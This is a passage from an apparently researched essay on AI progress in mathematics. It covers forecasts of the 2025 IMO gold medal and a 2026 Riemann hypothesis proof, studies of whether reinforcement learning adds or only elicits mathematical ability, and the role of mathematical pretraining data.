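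Others were more optimistic. One commenter thought most people working in deep learning would have put the probability above 16%. Christiano found this plausible, but guessed that most academics in AI would agree with him. Another commenter gave 30%, suspecting that the problem would be easier than most people thought. A play-money prediction market on the question was at 58% soon after it opened, but a trader who thought this was far too high bet it down to 40%.

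Much of this discussion assumed that a winning system would use methods built for Olympiad problems. Christiano expected conventional programs to handle most geometry problems and many inequalities, so he thought an AI could win gold in a lucky year without solving anything hard. A former silver medallist who had helped judge a similar competition thought a dedicated system might have scored 35 points on the 2015 problems. OpenAI's model got that score in 2025, but it used a general method.

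Christian Szegedy, a leading advocate of autoformalization, was an early optimist about this different route, which he described in a 2020 paper titled "A promising path towards autoformalization and general artificial intelligence". Hendrycks and colleagues cite his argument that work on formal provers alone was an impractical way to reach world-class mathematical reasoning. Models would also have to understand mathematics as people write it, because translating it all into formal language by hand would take too long. He was right that ordinary language would matter, but calling a path promising does not predict how soon it will succeed.

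### Was the gold medal predictable?

By mid-2025, an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) no longer seemed remote. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI noted in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* that AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's specialised system for formal proofs, had solved four of the six IMO problems in 2024, and that the best general models could solve two of the six in the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. He gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold, mainly because the problems might happen to suit it.

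After the result, one participant in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* wrote that it "was obviously going to happen". Another replied that the prediction market had stood at about 40% just before the announcement. It had fallen from around 85% as the year went on. Many traders therefore expected gold eventually but not that summer.

A third participant pointed out that many forecasts hadn't distinguished between a formal system like AlphaProof and a general language model, and doubted that anyone had predicted gold for a general language model. Not everyone at OpenAI had expected it either. Wei told Sequoia Capital that he had thought IMO gold in 2025 was really unlikely when Noam Brown asked him about it in his first week at the company.

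One argument that the gold medal was predictable used estimates by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete by how long those tasks take a person. OpenAI's o3 could do tasks of about 20 minutes with 80% reliability. It had been public for three months, and companies' internal models might be another six months ahead. If task length doubled every three months, internal models nine months ahead of o3 could do tasks of 160 minutes. Contestants have an average of 90 minutes per problem, and gold required 83% of the points, so a gold medal looked within reach.

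But the same method can give the opposite answer. Google's Deep Think scored about 50% on the USA Mathematical Olympiad in May 2025. Going from 50% to 80% reliability on tasks of the same length takes about two doublings, or six months, and the IMO was two months away. Someone who already knows the result can choose a starting point, doubling time and allowance for unreleased models that make it look inevitable. But the person who made the first calculation said he had also used METR's research to predict the medal beforehand.

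Luck also played a part. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) found that the five problems the models solved were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any AI had solved. With a harder set, the same models could easily have missed gold, and Christiano's 8% would have seemed sensible. It was therefore much easier to foresee that AI would win a medal soon than that it would win one in 2025.

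### Forecasting research mathematics

Forecasters did well over a shorter period on FrontierMath. In a survey that Epoch AI analysed with two other organisations, 421 people predicted what the best score would be at the end of 2025. The median forecast was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The best score was 2% when the survey opened, but o3 reached 24% soon afterwards. The organisers then updated the reference figures, so those who answered later had to extrapolate much less.

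The AI Digest, which ran the survey, recruited respondents mainly through social media and its newsletter, and half of them expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, so they weren't a typical group. Their accuracy on FrontierMath shows that people who took rapid progress seriously could forecast a benchmark a year ahead, but their forecast for Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, was 20 points too low.

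New mathematics was harder to forecast because there was no score to extrapolate. Around 2025, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thought AI could plausibly become vastly superhuman at mathematics in the late 2020s or early 2030s, while still doing worse than people at most office jobs. About a year later, he wrote that he had, if anything, underestimated the pace.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, was more doubtful. In March 2025 he bet Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers on its own that were as good as the best few of 2025, at a cost comparable to that of human experts. He offered three-to-one odds, which makes sense only if he thought his chance of losing was below 25%.

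After the Olympiad result that July, Litt asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, was clearly on the horizon, and answered "Obviously not" in a post that the blogger Simon Willison quoted. He explained that contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. He expected AI to have trouble with long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data, but said some or all of these problems might be solved soon.

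In January 2026 he was still cautious. He told Epoch AI in *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* that the open problems AI had solved were about as hard as an easy or medium IMO problem. He doubted that the models raised mathematicians' productivity by more than a percent or two. He thought the main obstacle was that they couldn't do any task that takes a person six months. If they started to do such tasks in software engineering, he would not be surprised to see high-quality mathematical research too.

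A month later he wrote that he had slowly revised his expectations over the past year and now expected to lose the bet, as Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) reports. This was before the most famous results of the year. In April, Quanta Magazine wrote that no single new result was yet a world-beating breakthrough. The mathematician Terence Tao told the magazine that AI had become really useful for many tasks in 2025, but said the work involved a lot of "throwing things at the wall to see what sticks".

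The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came on 20 November 2026, 16 months after Litt's "Obviously not". His answer was wrong if he meant that a proof was many years away, but he had denied only that one was clearly on the horizon. Hardly anyone else expected it either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Metaculus users expected a proof in the 2040s as recently as July, and in about 2035 just before the announcement. Many of them don't update old forecasts, so people that week probably expected a proof sooner than these dates suggest. Claude had estimated a 0.05% chance of a proof within a 40-day window.

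The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was more careful. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he recalls that someone at dinner the night before the announcement asked him whether an AI proof was still several years away. He replied that one shouldn't be sure of such things anymore.

### How far the experiments should have moved a sceptic

These forecasts show what people believed, but the forecasters could have underrated the evidence. Bayes' rule is a way to work out how much a sceptic should have learned from the experiments of 2020 to 2022. It multiplies the initial probability of each possible future by how likely the evidence would be in that future, then rescales the results to total 100%.

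Suppose that at the start of 2020 a sceptic estimates when AI will first solve a famous open problem. She gives a 10% chance that it will happen by the end of 2026, 60% that it will happen later, and 30% that it never will. She assigns most of the 10% to specialised provers.

| Possible future | Before | Weight | Before × weight | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 30% | 1 | 30 | 15% |
| After 2026 | 60% | 2 | 120 | 61% |
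| By 2026, with a specialised prover | 7% | 5 | 35 | 18% |
| By 2026, with a general model | 3% | 4 | 12 | 6% |

These numbers are illustrative. The weights are higher for futures where success comes by 2026 because rapid early gains are more likely if success is close. A specialised prover gets a slightly higher weight than a general model because most of the experiments involved training on mathematics. The weights are not very large because the experiments could also have been the start of slow progress. The models wrote short proofs, and further training on competition problems improved their scores by only a few points.

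The sceptic now puts the probability that AI will eventually solve a famous problem at 85%, up from 70%. Her probability that it will happen by 2026 has more than doubled, to 24%, but she still thinks it unlikely. Her probability that a general model will do it by then has risen only from 3% to 6%.

Someone more impressed by the experiments might square all the weights, so that they run from 1 to 25. The probability of eventual success would then be 94%, and the probability of success by 2026 about 45%, but the probability that a general model would succeed by 2026 would still be only 10%. To consider that likely, the sceptic would have to start out much more confident in general models or wait for better evidence, which came with o1 and R1-Zero less than a year before the Olympiad gold medals.

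## Does reinforcement learning add mathematical ability or bring out what pretraining put there?

The o1 and R1-Zero results, which should have moved a sceptic most, came from reinforcement learning on checked answers. Researchers disagree about what this training does. Some think the base model could already solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solves, but rarely did, and that reinforcement learning only made it succeed more often. If so, pretraining determines which problems a model can solve. Others think reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

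### Pass@k

Most of the evidence uses pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Pass@k is the average of this chance over all the problems, and pass@1 is the ordinary score.

Researchers don't know *p*, so they make a larger number of attempts, *n*, and count the correct ones, *c*. They then calculate how likely a random selection of *k* of those attempts would be to include a correct one:

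pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. If 2 of 16 attempts are correct, pass@8 for that problem is 1 − 3,003/12,870, or 77%.

Suppose a test has 100 problems. A base model solves each of them with probability 5%. After reinforcement learning, the model solves 60 of them with probability 90% and never solves the other 40.

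| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 8 | 34% | 60% |
| 18 | 60% | 60% |
| 64 | 96% | 60% |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 60% |

The trained model is the better choice for a single answer. But the base model matches it at 18 attempts, and at 256 the base model solves 40 problems that the trained model no longer solves. In this example, training made the model far more reliable but didn't enable it to solve anything new.

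### The base model catches up

Real models often behave like this. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on six mathematics benchmarks, from GSM8K to the 2024 AIME. They used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On undergraduate problems from Google's Minerva project, the largest base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

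In one training run by Yue and colleagues, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On the AIME, the trained model solved almost no problems that the base model had never solved. They also calculated the probability the base model assigned to a trained model's solutions to two AIME problems. These solutions were about as probable as the base model's own more typical ones.

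Pass@k can detect new ability when training adds it. The researchers tested a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on solutions from its much stronger R1, and the trained model beat the base model at every number of attempts. Learning from a better model's solutions had expanded the range of problems it could solve, which none of six different reinforcement learning algorithms did.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identifies 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. On average, 23.5% of its attempts succeeded, so these problems were already within its ability before reinforcement learning.

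### Borrowing a few tokens

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the exact places in a solution where a model trained with reinforcement learning does better than its base model. They applied reinforcement learning to Qwen3-4B-Base, which raised its score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Then they had the base model write solutions while a program compared the two models' top choices at every token. When the choices differed, the program inserted the trained model's choice; otherwise the base model continued as usual.

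The program inserted only about 4% of the tokens, but the score rose to 18.4%, an increase equal to 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning. The assisted solutions were almost twice as long as the base model's own.

Some of the gain came from the trained model's first word, which was always "Alright". Making the base model begin that way raised its score to 13.2%. The trained model also often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but a rule that inserted "Wait" at likely places lowered the base model's score to 4.5%. Starting with "Alright" and then using the base model's own top choice wherever the two models differed gave only 14.7%. Most of the gain therefore came from the particular choices the trained model had learned to make.

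With more attempts, the base model caught up with the trained model, but the combination of the two did better than either:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model | Base model with borrowed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The lead over the base model at 256 attempts could be due to chance, but the lead over the trained model probably isn't. So the trained model's choices were useful for more problems than its own pass@256 suggests. Zhang, Lu and colleagues don't conclude that reinforcement learning created solutions the base model could never have written. In a solution of about 6,200 tokens, 4% is about 250 choices, and each one affects everything after it, so the small percentage doesn't mean that the model learned very little.

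### Rewards from a coin toss

If reinforcement learning mainly brings out existing ability, it might work even with a bad reward. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics. They measured its progress on MATH-500, a sample of the MATH benchmark, where it initially scored 49.4%.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
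|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| A coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 points |

A coin toss contains no information about mathematics, so the model can't have learned any from it. Shao and colleagues therefore looked for an existing habit that training might have strengthened. Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it couldn't run the code. Solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. After training with any of the bad rewards, about 90% or more of the solutions contained code.

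Writing code more often can explain only part of the gain. If the success rates with and without code had stayed the same, raising the share of answers that use code from 65% to 90% would have added about 8 points, and using code every time would have added 11.5.

In a revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the strengthening effect of random rewards to the limit that GRPO places on each change in a token's probability. Random rewards should push the probability down as often as up, but the limit restricts downward pushes more when the probability is already high. Suppose the limit is 20% and a token has a probability of 90%. A downward push has no further effect once the probability reaches 72%, while an upward push would stop having an effect only at 108%, which no probability can reach. Tokens that already have a high probability therefore tend to gain. *Exploration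 vs Exploitation* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the limit makes a model more decisive under random rewards, but that this is not enough to improve its score.

The result depends heavily on the model. Bad rewards helped other Qwen2.5 models, with some exceptions, but they rarely helped Llama models or the Allen Institute's OLMo 2, and sometimes made them worse. OLMo 2 improved substantially only with rewards for correct answers. The experiment is good evidence that pretraining affects what reinforcement learning can do, but it doesn't show that correct rewards are unnecessary in general.

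Qwen may also have seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) blames such contamination for unreliable results in reinforcement learning, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that bad rewards lead Qwen models to recall memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* questions whether this is the whole explanation, because it also reports gains from training problems that don't appear among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources. But in Shao and colleagues' tests, the effect was much smaller on the 2025 AIME, whose problems were new to every model they used. Rewards that didn't depend on the correct answer changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

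The starting score of 49.4% is another reason for caution. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticise several papers on reinforcement learning, including this one, for comparing trained models with base models whose scores were too low. In *CircuitLens* (Chen, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), the same Qwen model scores 66.8% on MATH-500 before any reinforcement learning and only about 69% afterwards. If the starting score were 66.8%, coin-toss rewards would have added about 4 points and correct rewards about 12. Prompts and marking differ between the papers, so these figures are rough, but much of the original gain may have come from the model learning to present its answers in the expected way.

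### Lucky guesses

Pass@k can also be criticized for counting a correct answer however the model got it. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses per problem would find about 64% of the answers. Models can improve on random guessing by ruling out implausible numbers. The base model's success over many attempts could therefore be partly luck.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced a stricter version of pass@k that counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning. The base model caught up under ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed well ahead under the stricter measure on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, even at 1,024 attempts.

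They also explain how a reward that depends only on the answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's solutions are sound. Sound solutions reach the right answer 90% of the time, and flawed ones reach it 30% of the time. The average reward is then 0.42 and the standard deviation 0.49. A solution's advantage is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, so sound solutions have an average advantage of about +0.97 and flawed ones about −0.24. Training makes sound reasoning more common as long as it leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. But training also rewards flawed solutions that happen to reach the right answer, and in Wen and colleagues' training run many solutions with correct answers still contained errors.

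The researchers used an 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek to grade the reasoning, because there were too many solutions for people to check. It graded each solution several times, and the trained model kept its lead on the AIME even when the reasoning counted as correct only if every grade was favourable. But DeepSeek had taught the grading model to reason using solutions from R1, so it may rate solutions written in a similar style more favourably. The researchers checked some of its grades on the hardest problems by hand.

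By the stricter measure, reinforcement learning gave little advantage on MATH-500 and the AMC, because the base model could already solve those problems properly within a few attempts. It gave no improvement on the Minerva problems. Many of these are about physics, and the model had trained only on mathematics with whole-number answers.

Lucky guesses probably inflate the base models' AIME scores, but they can't fully explain how base models caught up with RL-trained models in Yue and colleagues' experiments. The researchers read the base model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved and found at least one with valid reasoning for 24 of 25 problems. For the hardest AIME problems, they found valid reasoning for 5 of the 6 they could judge. Base models also caught up in programming, where it is almost impossible to pass all of a program's tests by guessing.

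### Problems gained and lost

A falling pass@256 can hide new ability if a model loses more problems than it gains. To check for this, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked individual problems through training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 MATH problems, with eight attempts at each problem per round. Early in training, the model began to solve some test problems that the base model had failed 256 times. At the same time, it stopped solving a growing number of problems that the base model could solve.

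They argue that ordinary training almost guarantees such losses. If one of eight attempts succeeds, the model's chance of success is probably around 1/8, and it would almost certainly solve the problem in 256 attempts, so more practice on that problem cannot improve pass@256. The practice makes the model repeat the solutions it already produces most often, which can make it lose approaches needed for other problems.

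To test this, the researchers trained the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts. A model normally learns nothing from such problems under GRPO, so they penalised every wrong solution, which shifts probability towards approaches the model hasn't tried. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's on two hard benchmarks, whereas training on problems the model already solved lowered it.

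A more refined version of the method raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30. On the other three benchmarks it did little more than match the base model. Failing 256 times doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model that solves a problem 1.2% of the time would still fail all 256 attempts about 5% of the time. The researchers analysed this kind of sampling error, but their experiments used only one base model and one set of training problems.

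### Longer training

ProRL, a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues, argues that the trained models in these experiments may not have trained for long enough. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) summarises ProRL as claiming that prolonged reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model could not solve even with extensive sampling. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu's team found new patterns of reasoning but also a loss in pass@k. Liu's team suspected that earlier experiments had covered too few subjects and stopped before the models began to explore.

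Some later evidence supports them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* finds that short training mostly improves formatting, while longer training modestly improves reasoning itself. But repeating the same problems for longer doesn't seem to help. When Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained for 20 rounds instead of 5, pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, and pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Longer training may need a supply of new problems hard enough for the model to learn from.

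### Experiments that control pretraining

Nobody outside Alibaba knows exactly what Qwen's pretraining data contained, so it is hard to say whether a skill was new to the model. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own 100-million-parameter models only on artificial word problems. They could set the number of arithmetic operations in each problem, and they counted a solution only if every step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

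The pretraining problems needed 2 to 10 operations. On new problems of that length, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but never pass@128, as in the experiments with Qwen. On longer problems, the result depended on which problems the model practised. Practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved occasionally, raised pass@128 by as much as 42%. It also helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. Practice on problems that were too easy or too hard for the base model helped much less.

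Researchers may disagree because their studies used different kinds of problems. Ordinary mathematics benchmarks resemble much of the text that models have already seen, so reinforcement learning has little left to add when models get many attempts at each problem. Studies that found new abilities often used unfamiliar puzzles, where models had more room to improve.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue also varied how much of the pretraining data came from a second setting, which had the same arithmetic but a different story. Reinforcement learning failed in that setting when it made up at most 0.1% of the data. When it made up 1%, the models learned to solve problems there with up to 20 operations, although their pretraining examples from that setting had only two. The researchers then split a fixed amount of computation between midtraining and reinforcement learning, both on problems of 11 to 14 operations.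 On the hardest problems, using both beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%.

*Primitives and Paths* reports an even simpler experiment with three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models learned two operations on strings of five digits. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then 12134. Before reinforcement learning, the models had mastered each operation separately but solved none of the 150 test problems that required combining them.

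Reinforcement learning didn't help two of the three models, because they never produced a correct combination that could earn a reward. After seeing 100 worked examples of combinations, one of those two, Qwen3-1.7B, solved 6.4% of the test problems with one attempt. Reinforcement learning then raised this to 45.2%, and pass@64, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, from 18.0% to 48.2%. The model was therefore also solving problems it had previously failed in 64 attempts.

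The remaining model, Google's Gemma-3-1B, went from 0% to 47.6% without any such examples. It had failed all 9,600 attempts at the test problems, but the researchers later found that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those rare successes were apparently enough for reinforcement learning to begin.

The effect may also depend on what happens between pretraining and reinforcement learning. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applies reinforcement learning directly to models partway through pretraining and finds that both pass@1 and pass@32 improve on GSM8K. According to *Primitives and Paths*, instruction tuning followed by reinforcement learning in these experiments tended only to concentrate the model on answers it already favoured. However, 32 attempts may be too few to show whether a base model would catch up.

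### When a rare success counts as an ability

Gemma's improvement is consistent with both views. Before training, the model very occasionally combined the operations, so in that sense it already had the ability, but no user would have got a correct answer from it.

The elicitation view is trivially true if any non-zero probability of success counts as an ability. A language model normally gives every token some probability, so with enough attempts it could write any proof, as could a program that picks tokens at random. Yue and colleagues accept this but point out that their base models succeeded within a practical number of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024. Success within that many attempts is a reasonable standard for short problems.

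For long proofs, there is little practical difference between reliability and ability. Suppose a proof has 200 steps and a model gets each step right 90% of the time. It will complete the proof about once in 1.4 billion attempts. If reinforcement learning raises its reliability to 99% per step, it will succeed about 13% of the time. The base model could usually do each step, but in practice only the trained model can prove the theorem.

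Whether a rare success is useful also depends on the verifier. A high pass@1,024 is much more useful in formal mathematics, where Lean can identify a correct proof automatically, than in informal mathematics, where a person has to find it.

The evidence best supports a middle position. For problems like those in its pretraining data, reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable. It can also teach a model to combine skills in ways it almost never managed before, if the model already has the separate skills and succeeds often enough to earn some rewards. None of these experiments found reinforcement learning producing mathematical ability without those existing skills and occasional successes.

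### Which stage gets the credit

Pretraining and reinforcement learning are both part of the general pipeline, so the pipeline could have caused most of the progress whether reinforcement learning adds ability or brings out what pretraining put there. The answer affects how much credit each stage deserves and which rival explanations remain plausible.

If reinforcement learning mostly brings out existing ability, larger models and better pretraining data must have expanded the range of problems that AI can solve. Mathematical text in pretraining would then be an important possible cause, especially since Qwen2.5-Math improved so much when rewarded by coin toss and other models did not. If reinforcement learning adds ability, the practice problems and their verifiers explain more of the progress. Mathematics has an unusually large supply of both, so some causes could be specific to mathematics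 in either case.

It is uncertain how far this applies to the leading models. The largest model in these comparisons had 32 billion parameters, and most of the training runs were tiny compared with those at companies such as OpenAI. Newer models also train on tasks where they use tools over many turns. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) cites work by Zhai and colleagues in which this kind of training took a model beyond what its base model could do.

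Meta reported a steady rise in pass@16 for Muse Spark, which is relevant evidence, but base models often need far more than 16 attempts to match models trained with reinforcement learning. A company could provide much better evidence by giving its base model and its finished model thousands of attempts at each problem, using problems written after pretraining and checking the reasoning as well as the answers. Even then, some of the base model's ability might come from earlier reinforcement learning, because developers now often include reasoning written by other trained models in midtraining data.

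## How much of the progress comes from work aimed at mathematics in particular?

If reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities that models gained in pretraining, it matters how much mathematics developers included in the pretraining data and whether they had to seek it out. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (Karimi Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues, 2025) reports that mathematical pages make up less than 1% of Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages that many developers use.

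### Mathematical text from the web

Much of that small share is also damaged before it reaches the training data. Web pages store formulas in several formats, and programs that extract ordinary text often drop or break them. A lesson on quadratic equations might come out as "x2 − 5x + 6 = 0, so x = or x =", with the exponent no longer raised and both solutions missing.

Developers have therefore built special collections of mathematical text. Minerva's had 38.5 billion tokens, ProofPile-2, used for the open model Llemma, had 55 billion, and DeepSeekMath's had 120 billion. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues at NVIDIA took the addresses of web pages that other researchers had identified as mathematical and fetched about 230 million of the original pages. They displayed each page in a text-only browser, which keeps formulas and code intact. A language model then removed menus and other clutter and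 rewrote every formula in the same notation. After filtering, they had 133 billion tokens.

To compare collections of mathematical text, the researchers took an 8-billion-parameter model already trained on 9 trillion tokens and trained it on 300 billion more. In each run, 30% of the new text came from one of the collections.

| Collection | Size in tokens | Score on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-CC-Math-3+ | 133 billion | 44.2% |
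| FineMath-3+ | 34 billion | 34.6% |
| MegaMath-Web | 264 billion | 31.6% |

Each model trained on about 90 billion tokens of mathematics, so the gap of almost 13 points comes from the choice of pages and how carefully they were extracted. FineMath-3+ is small enough that its model must have trained on everything two or three times, which may have lowered its score. Repetition can't explain why MegaMath-Web was the least useful collection, because it was also the largest.

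### Training with and without mathematics

All those runs included mathematical text, so they can't show what happens without it. Two results from earlier sections suggest that this text has a large effect. Minerva scored 13 to 25 points higher on MATH than PaLM models of the same size, and the models that Apple's researchers trained only on general web text stayed at chance in mathematics.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* cites a similar result for Meta's Llama models. Wang and colleagues gave Llama extra training on high-quality mathematical text, which substantially improved its mathematics both before and after reinforcement learning. Llama had mostly failed to benefit from the coin-toss rewards that helped Qwen, so Qwen's advantage may well have come from the mathematics in its pretraining.

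Training on general text also helps with mathematics. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025) reports experiments on models with under a billion parameters, in which the researchers left out one source of text at a time and measured the loss on samples of mathematics, code and general knowledge. Leaving out FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, raised the loss most on all three. Educational pages contain some mathematics lessons, and a model also has to understand the language used to state problems. Wikipedia contributed little to mathematics or code.

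Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment of this kind in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*. They assembled about 10 trillion tokens in seven categories, then removed either the mathematics or the code and replaced it with more of everything else, so all the models trained on the same amount of text. Including mathematics in place of other text raised scores in competitive programming by up to 37% but lowered scores on reasoning about code by up to 17%. A developer who adds mathematics may therefore weaken a model's other abilities.

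The kind of mathematics also mattered. Zhao and colleagues kept the total amount of mathematics fixed but increased the share of highly structured text that works through a problem in several steps. Scores on difficult mathematics rose substantially, while programming scores fell by only about 1%.

None of this evidence comes from a leading company's current models, and the effect could differ at their scale. Training on technical text improved even the largest Minerva model a lot on competition problems, but very little on grade-school ones.

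### Synthetic problems, experts and mathematicians

Developers can also generate mathematical text for training. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a model whose developers tried to make its pretraining as mathematical as possible. Questions with answers made up 46% of the data, and 19% was synthetic writing in the style of textbooks, lecture notes and teacher-student conversations. The other 35% came from a third source, filtered to remove logical errors, leftover formatting and text in other languages. The developers also estimated how many documents contained clear mistakes and checked whether the reference answers were right. They pretrained the model on 236 billion tokens of this mixture, about twice as many as in DeepSeekMath's collection.

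Much less is public about problems and gradings from experts. The 327 problems that OpenAI researchers wrote in Lean in 2022 raised a small model's competition scores by only a few points. Expert gradings could be more valuable today, because a model that grades informal proofs has to learn to recognize a good proof. But companies rarely disclose how many problems or gradings they buy, so outsiders can't measure the effect.

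The companies also work with mathematicians. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) has seven authors with posts outside Google, at places such as Berkeley, Brown and Caltech. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, reports that a new internal model's progress surprised "the mathematicians within OpenAI".

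Neither source shows that mathematicians made the models better. The mathematicians may write training problems and grade proofs, which would be a mathematics-specific cause of progress. They may also only choose questions and check answers once a model is finished, in which case they are guiding or testing it. The surprise at OpenAI fits slightly better with a general method that worked unexpectedly well than with a detailed plan for mathematics, but one sentence in a company announcement is weak evidence.

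### Learning mathematics from other subjects

Training aimed at mathematics would matter less if models also got better at mathematics by training on other things. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this by training Qwen3-4B-Base with reinforcement learning. One version was trained on 5,000 competition problems and rewarded for matching the answer key. Another was trained on 5,000 open-ended chat requests, with rewards from a model of human preferences that was never given a correct answer. The training was otherwise the same.

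| Test | Before | After mathematics | After chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 71.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| OlympiadBench (harder competitions) | 38.7% | 41.3% | 43.6% |
| AIME, 2024 to 2026 | 7.7% | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 58.5% | 82.9% | 82.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 61.2% |

Training on chat improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. On MATH-500, most of the gain came from fewer reasoning errors, and only a little from formatting answers correctly. Training on mathematics kept a small lead on the AIME, but with an 8-billion-parameter model, training on chat was slightly ahead there too, at 15.7% to 13.5%.

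This result seems to support strongly the idea that mathematics needs no special treatment, but only in post-training. The model solved 71.6% of MATH-500 before any of this training, and practice in conversation can hardly have taught it algebra, so it must have known the algebra already. How much of its ability comes from work aimed at mathematics therefore still depends on what Alibaba put into Qwen's pretraining. The runs were also short, at about three hours each, and don't show what much longer practice on hard problems would add.

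In the other direction, mathematics practice raised the programming score by 24 points, although the problems contained almost no programming. It raised the conversation score by about 26 points, though chat practice raised it by 57.

How a model learns mathematics seems to affect its other abilities. When Yin and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on 5,000 worked mathematics solutions, its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 43.4% to 10.1%. Even its MATH-500 score fell, to 65.8%. Reinforcement learning on mathematics left the GPQA score unchanged. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compares a range of models trained for mathematics and finds that some, but not all, carried their gains over to other subjects.

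Researchers disagree about whether training on program code helps with mathematics. *MobileLLM-R1* found that code helped mathematics more than mathematical web pages helped code. Zhao and colleagues found that adding code lowered mathematics scores by 14% overall, with much larger drops on hard competition problems than on grade-school ones.

The two results may differ because the researchers defined code differently. Zhao and colleagues removed comments and explanations from code. They put pages that mix code with explanation in a separate category, which they kept in the training data throughout. They suspect that earlier researchers credited code with benefits that came from the mixed pages.

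NVIDIA's results suggest that mixing mathematics and code in training data is useful. A model trained with Nemotron-CC-Math-3+ scored 43.5% on a programming test, compared with 29.2% with FineMath-3+, although nobody had selected the pages for their code. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues attribute the difference to about 4.3 million documents containing code snippets, which their method had kept intact. Training on "mathematical" text can therefore also improve a model's programming, which makes the effects of the two subjects hard to separate.

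### Comparing companies

Differences between companies provide another test, because they all use much the same pipeline but don't all give mathematics the same priority.

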